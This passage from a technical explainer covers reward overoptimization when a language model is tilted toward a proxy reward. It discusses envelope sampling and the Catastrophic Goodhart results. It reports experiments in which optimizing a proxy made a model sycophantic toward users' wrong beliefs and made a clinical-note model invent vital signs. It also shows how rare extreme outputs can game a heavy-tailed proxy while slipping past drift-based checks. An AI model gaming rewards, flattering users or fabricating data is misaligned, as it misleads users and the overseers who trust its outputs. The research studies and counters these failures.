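$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g,r).$$

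Tilting the model further toward the proxy reward raises the gold reward only while the two rewards have positive covariance on the tilted model's outputs. This covariance can become negative even if the proxy agrees well with the gold reward on the base model's outputs.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a badly fitted reward can lead to this. In its example, three outputs have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first output with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the third output. If it does, a reward model trained to convergence rates the third output infinitely higher than the first, and the exact optimum always produces the third.

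When the error in the learned reward is less extreme, the mean true reward rises and then falls as the tilt gets stronger. Suppose the base model gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and the learned rewards are 1, 0 and 2. Tilting raises the mean true reward from 0.20 to a peak of 0.34 at β = 0.74, with a drift of 0.53 nats. At β = 0.25, it has fallen to 0.07. A natural-gradient run aiming for β = 0.25 would pass through the peak, and stopping there would give a much better model than finishing the run, though one further from the β = 0.25 target. Training to convergence at β = 0.74 would give exactly the same model, so the benefit comes from the weaker tilt rather than from stopping before convergence.

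Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured the harm from exact tilting in a real language model. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. The experiment allowed only two outputs per question, the correct answer and the user's, so the researchers could compute the tilted distribution exactly. The proxy reward came from the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting at λ = 4 (β = 0.25) raised this to 37.7%. None of this increase came from training error, so a policy closer to the target would have been more sycophantic.

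Checking the proxy on the base model's outputs may not reveal such a problem. Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose bad outputs are rare but overrated by the proxy. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 1, and all others get 0 from both. The proxy is right on 99% of the base model's samples, but at β = 0.22, about half the tilted model's outputs are bad, even though the drift is only 1.6 nats.

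Their remedy is to choose more carefully which outputs people label before training. They assume the true reward lies within a certain range of the proxy and consider the tilted distribution for every reward in that range. They weight each output by the highest probability that any of these distributions gives it, then sample in proportion to these weights, a method called envelope sampling. In the trivia experiment, correcting the proxy with 256 labels on base-model samples left the error above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%.

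A similar difference appeared after actual DPO training of a model that writes clinical notes. The proxy rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. Another model rewrote the proxy's instructions using eight labelled notes, which came from either the base model or the envelope. After 128 updates, 19.8% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs when the labelled notes came from the base model, and 1.0% when they came from the envelope, compared with 1.6% before training. A language model, not a physician, judged the notes, and the experiment did not measure how close DPO came to the exact tilt that the theory assumes.

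Limiting drift may also fail to protect against a bad reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They prove that some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no drift if the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. These policies produce ordinary outputs nearly all the time and, very rarely, an output with an enormous proxy reward. When true utility is light-tailed, they are no better than the base model.

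For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the base model. A policy that produces outputs with rewards above 1,000 one time in 100 raises mean reward by about 15 points with 0.15 nats of drift. A policy that produces outputs with rewards above a million one time in 100,000 gives the same increase with about 0.0003 nats. Neither policy would trigger a stopping rule based on drift. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in this example because $Z$ is infinite at every β. A real model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its optimum exists, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

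With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the result is the opposite. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true utility is unbounded and also light-tailed, the exact optimum's mean utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. Getting close to the exact target is then a good thing, even at small β. Independence is essential, however. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among outputs of middling quality. Selecting for a high proxy score then favours those outputs, and true utility stays bounded. (They give its limit as 0, while direct calculation gives 1.)

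Of two open reward models tested, one gave scores that looked light-tailed on random token sequences. The other's scores looked light-tailed on text written by a chat model, but the evidence from random sequences was ambiguous. In a search for token sequences with extreme scores, using the best one found in 1% of outputs would require 13.35 nats of drift and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme ones.

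If reward models are light-tailed, independent errors can't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are linked, so that outputs the proxy overrates tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, and give answer length as an example. A proxy might learn to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data, and keep rewarding it after it stops helping. A policy that reached the exact optimum for such a proxy would write overly long answers, and a smaller β would make them longer.
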